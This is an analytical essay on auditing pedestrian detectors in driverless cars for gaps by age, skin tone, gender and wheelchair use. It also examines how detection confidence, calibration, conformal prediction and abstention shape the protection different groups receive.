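An audit starts with recorded street images. Annotators draw a box around every pedestrian and record which group each person seems to belong to, which is often hard to tell from a photograph. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) tried to label the skin tone of every pedestrian in a large American driving dataset. They found that the same annotator often gave different answers when shown the same picture twice, largely because many pictures were tiny. They therefore kept only boxes of at least 10,000 pixels, roughly 70 wide and 140 high, and for most of these had three paid workers vote on the label. This made the labels more consistent but excluded distant pedestrians, who are among the hardest to detect.

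The auditor then runs the detector and matches its boxes to the annotators' boxes. Anyone without a match counts as missed. Two boxes usually match if the area they share is at least half of the area they cover together. For example, if the detector's box is the right size but sits a quarter of its width too far to one side, the overlap is 0.75 divided by 1.25, or 60%, and the person counts as detected. Some audits use a threshold of 75%, which the same box would fail, although a car that acted on it would still brake.

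The result also depends on the detection threshold, so a miss rate reported without its threshold means little. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested a small version of YOLOv12, a widely used type of detector. It missed 5.9% of pedestrians when they kept every box, 19.8% at a threshold of 0.25 and 62.0% at 0.75.

These audits mostly leave out false alarms, because a false alarm involves no real pedestrian whose age or skin tone could be recorded. In face recognition, a false match always involves a particular person, so auditors can compare both false matches and missed matches between groups.

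Auditors commonly use a two-proportion z-test to check whether a gap in miss rates between two groups could be due to chance. The test divides the gap by the amount such gaps would typically vary if both groups had the same miss rate. By convention, a result above about 2 counts as statistically significant.

A gap that passes the test may still come from something other than the group itself. Suppose a detector misses 10% of people in every group by day and 40% at night. If a fifth of one group's images and half of another's were taken at night, their overall miss rates are 16% and 25%. The nine-point gap disappears when we compare day with day and night with night. That is the right comparison for an engineer looking for the cause. But if the second group does walk more at night, its members face a higher risk, and the uncontrolled figure describes their situation better.

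### Age, gender and skin tone

In one of the broadest audits, published in its final form in 2025, researchers from King's College London and Peking University ran eight detectors on 8,311 images from four driving datasets. Two annotators labelled the images independently, and a third person settled disagreements. The table gives the average miss rates of the eight detectors.

| Group | All images | Day | Night |
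|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 43.89% | 41.25% | 63.20% |
| Adults | 23.75% | 18.80% | 37.72% |
| Female pedestrians | 21.52% | 17.32% | 36.57% |
| Male pedestrians | 20.32% | 17.24% | 33.20% |
| Darker skin | 29.71% | 27.16% | 44.01% |
| Lighter skin | 30.15% | 27.31% | 47.17% |

The gap between children and adults is by far the largest, averaging 20.14 percentage points, and all eight detectors missed children more often than adults. The detectors varied widely, though. The worst missed 61% of children and 45% of adults, while Cascade R-CNN, one of the best, missed 27% of children and 5% of adults. Cascade R-CNN's gap is slightly wider in percentage points and much wider in relative terms, since it was about five times as likely to miss a child as an adult. But it was still far less likely to miss a child than the worst detector was.

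The same problem with scales arises when comparing day and night. The gap between the miss rates for children and adults grows from 22 points by day to 25 at night, but the ratio between them falls from 2.2 to 1.7, because the detectors also miss many more adults in the dark. Reporting only one of these measures therefore amounts to choosing whether detection looks less equal at night.

By day, the detectors missed male and female pedestrians at almost the same rate. At night, all eight missed female pedestrians more often, by an average of 3.4 points, and the difference was statistically significant for six of them. The reason for the difference isn't clear.

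For skin tone, the final study found no average disadvantage for darker-skinned people. In August 2023, IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Cars May Be Biased Against Skin Color, Children* (2023) reported a 7.52% disparity from an earlier version of the same research. King's College London's press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), said the bias against darker skin grew in poor light. In the final version, the difference favors darker-skinned people by 0.44 points on average and by 3.16 points at night.

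Between the two versions, the age gap moved only from 19.62 to 20.14 points and the gender gap from 1.1 to 1.19, so a general change in the detectors or the method is unlikely. Weighting the old results differently cannot explain the new average either. In the final results, the worst detector for darker-skinned people missed them 3.39 points more often than lighter-skinned people, so no weighting of the eight detectors could give 7.52. The change must lie in the skin-tone labels, the images that carry them, or the calculation for that attribute, but it is unclear which.

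The labels almost certainly date from 2019. The final study uses 3,513, the same number Wilson and colleagues collected for their training images, and its percentages fit their group sizes of 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people. The comparison therefore covers only people who appear large in the picture.

Even there, the average of 0.44 combines differences in opposite directions. All four general-purpose detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often, by between 1.4 and 3.9 points. Three of the four detectors designed for pedestrians missed darker-skinned people more often, by between 1.4 and 3.4 points. If a company chose one of those three, the average would not reflect the gap in its own detector. All three also missed more than 40% of both groups, which is a more basic problem.

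In the press release, one of the researchers was "quite sure" that commercial cars had the same biases, because manufacturers usually build on the same open-source systems. The tests used research detectors on single images, so this was a large extrapolation even before the skin-tone result changed.

Wilson and colleagues' paper is often cited as the original evidence that detectors miss darker-skinned pedestrians. Khoshkdahan and colleagues, for instance, cite it for a higher miss rate. But Wilson and colleagues measured average precision, a score that combines how many people a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right, across all thresholds. With the strict 75% overlap rule, eight models averaged 67.1 for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 for darker-skinned people. With the usual 50% rule, they averaged 92.0 and 91.4. The detectors found both groups about equally well, but drew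 less accurate boxes around people with darker skin. This is a different failure from not detecting someone, though it might matter to a planner that has to pass close by.

The researchers checked whether partial hiding or time of day explained the gap under the strict rule. When they removed people who were partly hidden, the gap widened slightly to 12.5 points. The gap in daytime images alone was about the same as in the full set. At night, the detector did better on darker-skinned people, but only 15 of them appeared in the night images. The researchers acknowledged that their main test set was small, with 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people. Confirming a true gap of five points would have taken about 12,000 and 4,000, respectively.

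Later work hasn't settled the matter. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, tested a newer type of detector on a dataset with detailed skin-tone labels. It generally did better on lighter skin. When they kept only images in which everyone had the same skin tone, it did better on darker skin by every measure except its confidence in correct detections. In a driving simulator, where figures with different skin tones wore similar clothes and appeared in the same weather, skin tone made little difference, although they had only one figure for each tone. A designer should still test any new system for a skin-tone gap, because the direction of the gap evidently depends on the detector and the images.

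### Why detectors miss children

The finding about children has held up much better. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, compared 33 older detection methods on photographs of pedestrians. Of these, 27 had higher miss rates for children, including all 24 of the most accurate. The average gap was about 4 percentage points, and about 7 for the best 24. (The paper prints these as 0.04 and 0.07 "percentage points", but they are differences between proportions.)

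This evidence is weaker than 33 methods might suggest. A single annotator labelled all 589 people in the images, of whom 7%, or about 41, were children. A gap of 4 points among 41 children amounts to fewer than two children. The paper's significance test treated the methods as its sample, but all 33 were tested on the same children, so if two of those children were standing awkwardly, most of the methods would have missed the same two. The 2025 audit also tested its eight detectors on one set of children, but that set is much larger and the gap is wide enough for the finding to hold despite this objection.

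Children could be harder to detect for several reasons. Brandão suggests that they are scarce in training images, partly because they are at school when researchers take pictures. They also run, play and bend down more than adults do. Their size may matter too, since detectors of all kinds do badly on small bounding boxes. The King's College London and Peking University team found that children's boxes and the boxes of missed pedestrians both tended to be small. This fits the size explanation, but to prove it, an auditor would have to compare children with adults who appear the same size in the image.

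Comparing how well a detector finds children and adults can mislead if the audit controls for their size in the image. A person's height in an image is proportional to their real height divided by their distance, so a 1.1-metre child 30 metres away looks as tall as a 1.75-metre adult about 48 metres away. If a detector depended only on height in the image, it would detect both equally well, and an audit that controlled for image size would find no gap. But a car approaching at 50 km/h would detect the child 18 metres, or 1.3 seconds, later than the adult. An audit can legitimately control for distance, since children may just happen to stand further away in a particular dataset. But controlling for image size also removes the effect of children being smaller than adults at the same distance, which is the disadvantage the audit is meant to find.

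A simulator can separate the two, because the researcher decides who stands where. In Pathiraja and colleagues' simulation, the detector did worse on small bodies overall, but the difference in its confidence disappeared for pedestrians close to the car. If real detectors behave the same way, they disadvantage children mostly by detecting them late, which matters most on fast roads.

The simulation also shows that a gap in detection can shrink because fog makes the detector worse for everyone. The largest difference in detection between any small figure and any larger one was 9.5 points in clear weather and 3.2 points in fog at three-quarters of the maximum density.

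Body position also affects who is missed, though less than size does. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used annotators' existing joint markings to calculate how each of 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities was standing. At a threshold of 0.25, the eight detectors they tested missed 22.5% of people on average.

| Comparison | Average gap in miss rate |
|---|---|
| Legs together rather than apart or bent | 6.8 points |
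| Arms straight rather than bent | 4.9 points |
| Seen from the side rather than from behind | 6.3 points |
| Seen from the side rather than from the front | 3.0 points |
| A lower-body joint hidden | 21.1 points |
| An upper-body joint hidden | 12.2 points |
| Part of the head hidden | 4.7 points |

All these gaps are statistically significant, but in a sample this large, even a gap of half a point would be. The researchers therefore also calculated an effect size, which doesn't grow with the sample, and found that the differences due to pose are small and the effect of hidden legs is substantial. When they repeated the analysis on people more than 110 pixels tall, the gaps for pose barely changed, so image size doesn't explain them.

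A car particularly needs to detect people seen from the side, who are often crossing the road, and people with their legs together, who are often waiting at the kerb. But almost everyone who walks is in both positions every day, so a miss due to pose is closer to a random miss than to a systematic one. Misses due to hidden legs are spread less evenly, because a parked car that hides an adult's legs may hide a small child completely.

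### Wheelchair users

A wheelchair is much closer to a lasting feature, and there is less evidence about how often its users are missed. According to *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026), the widely used driving datasets don't distinguish pedestrians who use mobility aids from those who don't. An auditor who uses such a dataset without adding labels can't measure how often these pedestrians are missed. The King's College London and Peking University team left disability out of their audit because they thought annotators couldn't identify it consistently from a vehicle's camera. That is true of many disabilities but seems less true of wheelchair use at close range.

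Liu and colleagues built a dataset of more than 28,000 images of people walking and of people using canes, walkers and wheelchairs, including wheelchair users with somebody pushing them. They trained seven detectors on part of it and tested them on the rest. The best reached an average precision of 49.5% across nine categories. A detector scored lower if it found a wheelchair user but labelled them an ordinary pedestrian, even though a car would still have detected a person, so the 49.5% doesn't mean that the best detector missed half of the people.

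There are other reasons not to read the results as miss rates for wheelchair users on the road. The people in the images were graduate students who didn't normally use mobility aids, and they swapped equipment during filming. The camera stood on a four-metre pole in a car park. And results for a detector trained on thousands of images of wheelchairs are weak evidence about one whose training images contained hardly any.

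Other collections also have limits. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025), which concerns traffic lights that could detect people who need more time to cross, describes an earlier set of over 17,000 images from hospitals and other indoor spaces, and another of 5,819 images. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) photographed various real wheelchairs and tested whether software could tell the types apart. It did well on clear images and worse on heavily blurred ones. They aimed to help vehicles accommodate wheelchair users as passengers, so they didn't measure how often a detector misses a wheelchair user. Their 467 images show how much wheelchairs vary in frame, propulsion and accessories, and an audit that included only one wheelchair model could miss most of that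 variety.

The demographic audits described here all used camera images, so their results may not carry over to lidar. Darkness and skin tone should affect lidar less, but a small body still returns fewer laser points than a large one at the same distance, and a lidar detector trained on few examples of wheelchairs may fail to recognise them. Brandão expected real accident patterns to differ from his results partly because of the difference in sensors, and called for separate study of lidar.

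### How many people are behind a percentage

Readers can often work out how many people an audit included from its published percentages. In the 2025 audit, three detectors missed 54.93%, 61.97% and 33.80% of children at night. These percentages match 39, 44 and 24 out of 71, and all the other night-time figures for children also fit a total of 71. The same method gives about 591 children in the whole audit, among more than 20,000 people with age labels.

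The first of the three detectors therefore missed 39 of 71 children, or 55%. The standard error of a proportion is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, so here it is the square root of 0.55 × 0.45/71, or 5.9 points. The 95% margin is about twice that, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 67%. The same detector missed 18% of adults at night, so the gap between children and adults is real. The researchers also concluded that darkness widens the gap, based on an average increase of three points, but the data can't support that conclusion when the margin on a single detector's figure for children is about twelve points.

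The wet-weather figures for children are less reliable. They are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that the sample had only 20 children. One detector missed 30% of children in rain and 40% in dry weather, but the wet-weather sample is too small to establish that rain helps. Of 20 children, 30% is six, and two more misses would have erased the difference.

The researchers tested whether having many more adults than children had distorted their findings. They discarded up to four-fifths of the adults at random and got almost the same gap each time, so the gap doesn't depend on the large number of adults. The test can't reduce the uncertainty about children, because every run used the same children.

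All these margins are valid only if each labelled box is independent evidence. Boxes from video are not independent, because consecutive frames show the same person in nearly the same position. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 boxes that show 50 children, 20 frames each. If results for the same child have a correlation of 0.5, the standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 19 × 0.5, or 10.5. The 1,000 boxes are then equivalent to about 95 independent ones, and the margin on a miss rate of 50% grows from 3 percentage points to 10. If the detector always gives the same result for the same child, the boxes are equivalent to only 50. Liu and colleagues' 28,000 images come from three recordings made on one day, so they contain far less information about how people differ than 28,000 independent images would.

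### From missed images to injuries

A car's detector gets many images of each pedestrian as the car approaches, and it only has to detect them early enough for the car to react. A miss rate of 44% therefore doesn't mean that the car would hit 44% of the children in its path. The extra images help less if the detector keeps missing the same people.

If a detector misses people in half of all frames and a car gets ten frames before it must brake, the chance that the detector misses someone in all ten depends on how the misses are distributed.

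| How the misses are distributed | Chance of missing someone in all ten frames |
|---|---|
| Every frame is an independent coin toss | 0.1% |
| Half of people are missed in 90% of frames, the other half in 10% | 17% |
| Half of people are missed in every frame, the other half in none | 50% |

The miss rate per image is 50% in every row. Two groups could therefore have identical miss rates in an audit of single images, even if members of one were over a hundred times more likely to go undetected until it was too late. Auditors would come much closer to measuring danger by following each person through a recording and noting how far away they were when the tracker first confirmed them.

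Late detection is only one of four factors that multiply to give a group's expected injuries: the number of times its members encounter the cars, the probability that the software detects them too late, the probability that a late detection leads to a collision, and the probability that the collision injures them. Speed affects the last three. A car may also stop less readily for some people after detecting them, which an audit of detection would not show. On the other hand, a planner may avoid an obstacle that the detector never identified as a person.

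A group with a lower error rate can still face a higher risk if its members meet driverless cars more often. Suppose one group's members each meet a driverless car 100 times a year, and the software detects them too late once in 100,000 encounters. Another group's members each meet one 400 times a year, and the software detects them too late once in 200,000. The second group has half the error rate, but each of its members faces twice the yearly risk of a late detection. The yearly risk matters more to an ex ante contractualist. Engineers looking for a fault in the detector would want the rate per encounter.

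To turn miss rates into risks, an operator would need to know how often its cars encounter people from each group, at what speeds and distances, in what light and on which kinds of road. It would also need records of injuries and near misses by group. The cars' lists of detections aren't enough to measure these encounters, because they leave out the people the software missed. Someone has to label a sample of the raw recordings or monitor the same streets with a separate sensor.

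Injury records alone are slow to reveal a problem that affects a small group. If a fleet has ten million encounters with pedestrians and injures nobody, a standard calculation puts the risk per encounter below about 3 in 10 million, with 95% confidence. If wheelchair users account for 1% of those encounters, the same record shows only that their risk is below about 3 in 100,000, a limit a hundred times higher. To find out sooner, an operator has to measure how late its software detects wheelchair users, using labelled recordings or volunteers on a closed track.

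## Weighing harms seen with different confidence

Even people whom a detector reports can get less protection than others. A planner that accounts for the detector's confidence will leave more room for a possible pedestrian scored 0.9 than for one scored 0.4. Leaving less room for the lower-scored detection is sensible if such detections usually turn out to be signposts, but troubling if they are usually children.

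### The expected-harm rule

The planner in *Risk in Stochastic and Robust Model Predictive Path-Following Control* (2023) must keep the expected severity of events such as collisions and strong decelerations below a fixed tolerance at every moment. For someone who may or may not be there, expected harm has three factors:

expected harm = probability that a person is there × probability of a collision if so × severity of the collision

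The confidence score supplies the probability term in the risk estimate. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) notes that if severity is constant, the planner only needs to compute the probability of a collision. Treating severity as constant saves time, but it ignores that the same impact may hurt one person far more than another.

There is a good case for discounting possible harms by confidence. Suppose a car must pass between two reported pedestrians, scored 0.9 and 0.4, and must go closer to one of them. If the scores are calibrated, then over a thousand such encounters, a car that always goes closer to the higher score will go closer to a real person about 900 times. A car that always goes closer to the lower score will do so about 400 times, and a car that ignores the scores and picks a side at random will do so about 650 times. Refusing to discount therefore puts more people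 at risk while giving extra room to objects mistaken for pedestrians, such as signposts.

Ex ante contractualists also discount complaints by how unlikely the harm is. But in the vaccine cases the children certainly exist, and the discount reflects their chance of escaping harm. Part of the car's discount reflects the possibility that nobody is there. If the object is a signpost, there is no complaint to discount, and if it is a child, the car's uncertainty does not make the child any safer.

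The objection to discounting harms by detection confidence is that if someone's score is low because they are small or use a wheelchair, the planner will tend to resolve trade-offs against them repeatedly. The strength of this objection depends on why the score is low.

One cause of a low confidence score is ambiguous evidence. A shape behind a parked van at dusk, for example, might be a person or a bin. Discounting the possible harm is easiest to defend in this case, because the low score has little to do with who the person is. The other two causes are miscalibration for one group and calibrated scores that carry less information about one group.

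### When the score is wrong for a group

Suppose the detector gives a child a score of 0.4, but detections of child-sized objects with that score are correct 70% of the time. It gives an adult across the road a score of 0.9, which is accurate. The car can keep left or keep right, and a collision would be equally severe for either person. These figures are invented.

| | Keep left | Keep right |
|---|---|---|
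| Chance of hitting the child, if there | 3 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of hitting the adult, if there | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |
| Expected collisions in 10,000 passes, using 0.4 for the child | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Expected collisions in 10,000 passes, using 0.7 for the child | 3.0 | 2.5 |

With the raw score, the planner keeps left. Over a million such passes, keeping left causes about 300 collisions, with 210 children among the victims. Keeping right would cause 250, with 70 children among the victims. Someone who cares only about total collisions would therefore want the score corrected, as would someone who cares only about the children.

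Loi and Heitz (2022) give a more general argument in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* In their example, Ann and Bob each use a score to make decisions about themselves, and the scores are calibrated for women but not for men. Bob will generally be worse off in expectation, because decisions work out better when the probabilities behind them are accurate. The parallel with pedestrians is imperfect because the car uses the scores, not the pedestrians. If those scores were too high for children, children would get extra protection and other people would be worse off.

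Correcting the scores for an age group is difficult because some reports are false alarms, which don't correspond to a real person and so have no age. The designer therefore has to sort reports by something the software can observe, such as the object's estimated height.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the claim, often made by philosophers, that calibration within groups makes a score "mean the same thing" whoever receives it, because everybody belongs to many groups. Among reports scored 0.4, those of children may be right 70% of the time and those made at dusk 30% of the time. Neither figure settles the probability that a report of a child at dusk is right. Requiring calibration within every possible group wouldn't solve this, because only a perfect predictor could meet the requirement. For any other predictor, one can define a group that contains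 exactly the cases it gets wrong.

Hu is right that calibration by age doesn't guarantee each child an accurate score, but there is still a practical reason to correct a known error. In the example, using 0.7 would prevent fifty collisions in a million passes, even though 0.7 is an average over children in very different situations.

### When calibrated scores say less about a group

Now suppose the detector is calibrated for both groups. Of 100 adults on the road, it scores 90 at 0.9 and 10 at 0.5. Of 100 children, it scores 36 at 0.9 and 64 at 0.5. Because the detector is calibrated, these counts determine how many false reports it also makes at each score.

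| | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Real people scored 0.9 | 90 | 36 |
| False reports scored 0.9 | 10 | 4 |
| Real people scored 0.5 | 10 | 64 |
| False reports scored 0.5 | 10 | 64 |
| Average score of a real person | 0.86 | 0.64 |

In both groups, reports scored 0.9 are correct 90% of the time, and reports scored 0.5 are correct half the time. Yet under the expected-harm rule, a real child gets an average weight of 0.64, while a real adult gets 0.86. Recalibration can't help because the scores are already calibrated.

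The weight missing from real children goes to false reports of children. The scores add up to 100 in each group, so the planner gives reports of children and reports of adults the same total weight. But about 36 of the 100 units for children go to false reports, compared with 14 for adults. To bring real children up to the adults' average, the planner would have to treat a child's score of 0.5 as about 0.84. This would raise the total weight on reports of children by 43%, and much of the increase would again go to false reports.

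*Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (Rastogi and Joachims, 2023) describes the same pattern in college admissions. A model gives 1,000 majority applicants a 0.9 probability of being qualified and another 9,000 a probability of 0.01. It has less information about 2,000 minority applicants and gives them all 0.1. Every score is calibrated, so about 200 of the minority applicants are qualified. But if the college reviews applicants in order of score, its 500 places fill up before anyone reads a minority application.

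Rastogi and Joachims attribute such differences to smaller amounts of data and to missing information, such as grades in advanced courses that some schools don't offer. Their remedy selects an equal share of the qualified applicants from each group, but is somewhat less efficient. In a small example with four places, it selects 3.0 qualified applicants on average, compared with 3.3 when ranking by score.

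Economists have long studied a version of this problem in hiring, where a test is noisier for one of two equally qualified groups. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) suggests that arguments for ignoring group membership may be misguided in such cases. The argument for considering group membership seems stronger on the road than in admissions, because admissions places are limited by design, while a car can often be careful with two people at once.

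Audits that report only miss rates, such as the one by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, don't show whether a detector's scores are wrong or merely uninformative. A gap in miss rates shows that real people in one group tend to get lower scores. To distinguish the two problems, an auditor must also count how many reports at each score are false.

### Whose probability should count

In the example of the child whose score is miscalibrated, the machine's score is 0.4, but evidence the designer could have had supports 0.7. A third candidate is the objective chance, which is how likely something really is, regardless of what anyone knows.

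The raw score should carry little moral weight, because the designer can check it. Frick relies on epistemic probability, which reflects what the decision-maker has reason to believe. According to Rüger, who agrees, Frick holds that it makes no moral difference whether a risk comes from chance in the world or from ignorance. On its own, this view would reward a company for not investigating, so Frick's condition that learning more would cost too much is important.

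Checking whether a detector's scores are accurate can take little work. Suppose annotators check fifty child-sized reports scored about 0.4, each of a different object, and find that 35 are real children. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 56% to 81%, which is enough to reject a rate of 40%. Once the recordings exist, one person could probably do the checking in a day.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve support the duty to obtain information that is easy to get with a variant of their medicine case. The unequal medicine is certain to favour Adam, but Teresa and both boys' guardians think each boy has an even chance of being favoured, and each guardian would accept that gamble. If Teresa skips an easy check, she can't justify her choice to Bill by saying that his guardian thought it was in his interest. A company would be in the same position if it told parents that everyone could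 expect to benefit from its cars, when an inexpensive check would have shown that the risk fell mainly on children.

Neither view gives an exact limit on spending when information is neither free nor ruinously expensive. A designer could at least be consistent. If the company would pay for a better sensor to prevent fifty collisions in a million passes, it should pay as much for labels that would prevent the same fifty.

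Steuwer bases complaints on objective risk and doesn't discuss people whose presence is in doubt. By the time the car approaches, a child is either at the kerb or not, so her presence is not a matter of objective chance. His view therefore seems to imply that a child who is there can complain about her objective chance of being hit, with no discount for the car's doubt about her presence. The car can't act on this, because it doesn't know whether she is there. Rüger also doubts that a moral theory should depend on objective physical chances, which may not exist.

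Still, an auditor working from labelled recordings knows who was there and can check how the software treated them. The averages of 0.86 and 0.64 measure that treatment. It seems sensible for the car to act on the best probability its designers could reasonably have obtained, and for auditors to judge the design by how it treats the people who are actually there.

### Track 17 and the child at the kerb

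A person's prospects also depend on how one describes that person. In *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, the philosopher Anna Mahtani imagines a doctor, Penelope, who has one dose of a medicine and is expecting two patients, Alice and Belinda. Reception tells her that Ms Smith has arrived and Ms Jones will be late. Penelope thinks Alice is equally likely to be Ms Smith or Ms Jones. A full dose is worth 10 to a patient, half a dose 4, and no dose 0.

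| Policy | Alice | Belinda | Ms Smith | Ms Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dose to whoever arrives first | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Half a dose each | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If Penelope lists her patients by first name, giving the full dose to the first arrival has higher expected value for both, so ex ante Pareto recommends it. If she lists the same two women by surname, that choice is much worse for Ms Jones. Mahtani borrows an image from the philosopher Gareth Evans and describes Penelope as keeping one dossier on Alice and another on Ms Smith. The two dossiers can support different calculations until Penelope learns that they are about the same person and merges them.

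A car's tracker also keeps records of people. Suppose a designer is choosing between two programs for encounters with a child at the kerb and an adult opposite. The tracker randomly assigns them the numbers 17 and 18. Program A tends to pass closer to the child, because the child's score is usually lower. The table gives invented collision risks per million passes.

| Program | Track 17 | Track 18 | The child at the kerb | The adult |
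|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Program A is safer for track 17 and for track 18 but more dangerous for the child at the kerb. A company that described people only by track number could honestly report that Program A improved everyone's prospects.

Mahtani considers two ways to repair ex ante Pareto. The first counts a policy as better for everyone if it is better under at least one complete list of descriptions. She shows that this nearly always amounts to picking the highest total expected well-being, since we can invent descriptions that spread the total evenly. She prefers the second, which requires the policy to be better under every such list. Programs A and B both fail that test, so the designer has to weigh the child's extra risk against the lower total without help from the principle.

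Her preferred reading is very demanding. Even when misses are random, "the person whom the glare hides" does badly, so it is rarely true that everyone gains. On this reading, Frick could no longer use the principle to defend a risky vaccine whose victims nobody can predict.

One could try to avoid this by allowing only descriptions that matter, such as "the child". Mahtani objects that choosing them is already a moral decision, which the principle was meant to make unnecessary. Steuwer favours descriptions that pick out a person whose identity is settled before the decision. Mahtani seems right that this is a substantive choice. But a company that reports risk by track number also makes a choice, and a worse one, because a track number is not a lasting part of anyone's identity.

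The comparison is limited because Mahtani's lists include only descriptions that the decision-maker knows each pick out exactly one person, whereas a real track 17 may be a signpost. Her point about dossiers still applies. The car's file on track 17 contains a score of 0.4, while the designer's file on child-sized reports shows that reports with that score are right 70% of the time. Until someone combines the two files, the planner will keep wrongly using 0.4 instead of 0.7.

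### Correcting the score, or looking again

A designer has four main practical responses, which suit different causes.

| Response | Ambiguous view | Scores wrong for a group | Scores that say less about a group | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate by group | Little help | Corrects the group's average | No help | Labelled reports for each group |
| Use a cautious upper bound | Some extra protection | Protects people while data are scarce | Helps only if set above what the evidence supports | More needless caution |
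| Slow down and look again | Often resolves it | Makes the first score matter less | Helps if the new view adds information | Frequent small delays |
| Hand over to a person | Helps if they see better and have time | Helps on the same terms | Helps on the same terms | Slower and possibly worse decisions for some groups |

With an upper bound, the planner uses the top of the plausible range instead of the best estimate. If seven out of ten labelled reports of wheelchair users at a given score are correct, the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 89%, so the planner would use 89%. With 700 correct out of 1,000, it would use 73%. This raises the estimate most for the people the company knows least about, and the company can reduce the resulting delays by collecting data.

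This reasoning does not apply when a score is accurate but uninformative. With enough data, the upper bound for the children scored 0.5 is also close to 0.5. Treating their score as 0.84 might still be right, but it would have to be justified by fairness to real children, since there is no evidence that the probability is higher.

Slowing down to look again can add information that the first view lacked. *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2015), a patent granted to Google, describes how software can weigh that information against the risk of getting it. The software estimates how much a change of speed or position would improve its information. It then adds up the possible bad consequences of the manoeuvre, each multiplied by its probability. If the total is too high for the expected gain in information, the software evaluates a different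 version, such as a smaller change of speed.

An example with invented numbers illustrates when a second look is worthwhile. Driving on does 100 units of harm if someone is there, and braking fully does 20 whether or not anyone is there. Easing off does 3 and gives the car time to detect for certain whether someone is there, so that it brakes fully only if necessary. If the score is treated as the probability that someone is there, then at 0.9 braking at once is best, with an expected harm of 20 against 21 for easing off. At 0.02, driving on is best, with 2 against 3.4 for easing off. At 0.5, easing off is best, with 13 against 20 for braking and 50 for driving on.

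Second looks are therefore most useful for middling scores, which are common among people the detector recognizes poorly. In the calibrated example, 128 of the 168 reports of children score 0.5, compared with 20 of the 120 reports of adults. If the car looked again at every report scored 0.5, most second looks would go to reports of children, without the car needing to know anyone's age. The car would also slow down for 74 false reports. This rule fails if the detector keeps giving the same person 0.5, as it might with someone in an unfamiliar type of wheelchair. Getting closer should help more with small bodies, which fill more of the image as the car approaches.

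The car can also direct its sensors toward places where a missed detection would do the most harm. In *Misdetection Risk-aware Adaptive LiDAR Sensing for Automotive Driving*, Hogendoorn, Wosten and colleagues map these places so that the lidar can give priority to areas such as crosswalks, where most pedestrians are likely to be. But if the map reflects only where people are supposed to cross, the lidar gives less coverage to people who cross elsewhere, as Elaine Herzberg did.

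### What conformal guarantees cover

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers that includes the truth at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The designer takes labelled examples that the model wasn't trained on and scores how badly each true label fits the model's output. With 99 examples and a 90% target, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. For a new image, the set includes every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off. A clear view might produce "pedestrian" alone, and a poor one "pedestrian, cyclist or signpost". The guarantee holds for any model, provided that new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones.

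But the 90% is an average. If 5% of cases are children, coverage of 91% for adults and 71% for children still meets it. Setting a separate cut-off for each group can bring each to 90%. Cresswell and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested this in experiments where people used the sets to help classify things. Equalizing coverage widened the differences between groups in both set size and benefit.

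In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reanalysed those experiments and calculated how much more the sets improved the odds of a correct answer for the group that benefited most than for the group that benefited least.

| Task | Groups compared | Extra benefit, one cut-off for all | Extra benefit, separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a photograph | Age | 26% | 51% |
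| Occupation from a biography | Gender | 12% | 33% |
| Emotion from speech | Gender | 1% | 28% |

They then used language models in place of the human participants to compare five conformal methods on four tasks. On every task, benefits tended to be less equal when coverage was more equal, and more equal when set sizes were more equal. The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. On the speech task, the figures were 11% and 79% with the language model, compared with 1% and 28% with people.

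These findings are not a good reason for a car designer to reject equal coverage, because a planner can guard against everything in a large set, while a person choosing one answer gets little help from it. The most important thing for a child at the kerb is that the set includes "pedestrian". Larger sets would still make the car hesitate more often around children, which would be somewhat worse for passengers and the traffic behind.

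A more serious limit is that many conformal guarantees don't cover people the detector misses. Taylor and colleagues point out that methods that check only objects the detector has already found ignore misses. A guarantee includes missed objects if the method calibrates the detection threshold or enlarges the boxes until they cover those objects. Enlarging fails when an image has no boxes, which is why two of the three detectors in a railway study couldn't meet their target.

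The definition of an eligible object can exclude people too. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) tests a method on pedestrians, vehicles and traffic facilities, but counts only those that fill at least a thousandth of the image. In a 640 by 480 pixel image, that excludes a person whose bounding box is smaller than about 11 by 28 pixels. A child falls below that size at a shorter distance than an adult.

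### Handing over uncertain cases

A system can also abstain when its confidence is low and leave the decision to a person. How evenly this treats groups varies widely. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) tested three image models on birds photographed against land or water, with a confidence threshold meant to let each model answer about 80% of the time. The answer rate for the group that got the fewest answers was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall rate. Measuring confidence differently cut those gaps to between 4 and 6 points but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points. On a second set of images, the same change narrowed the gap by about 3 and 4 points for two models and widened it slightly for the third. It also raised the error rate in the worst group by 5 to 7 points for all three.

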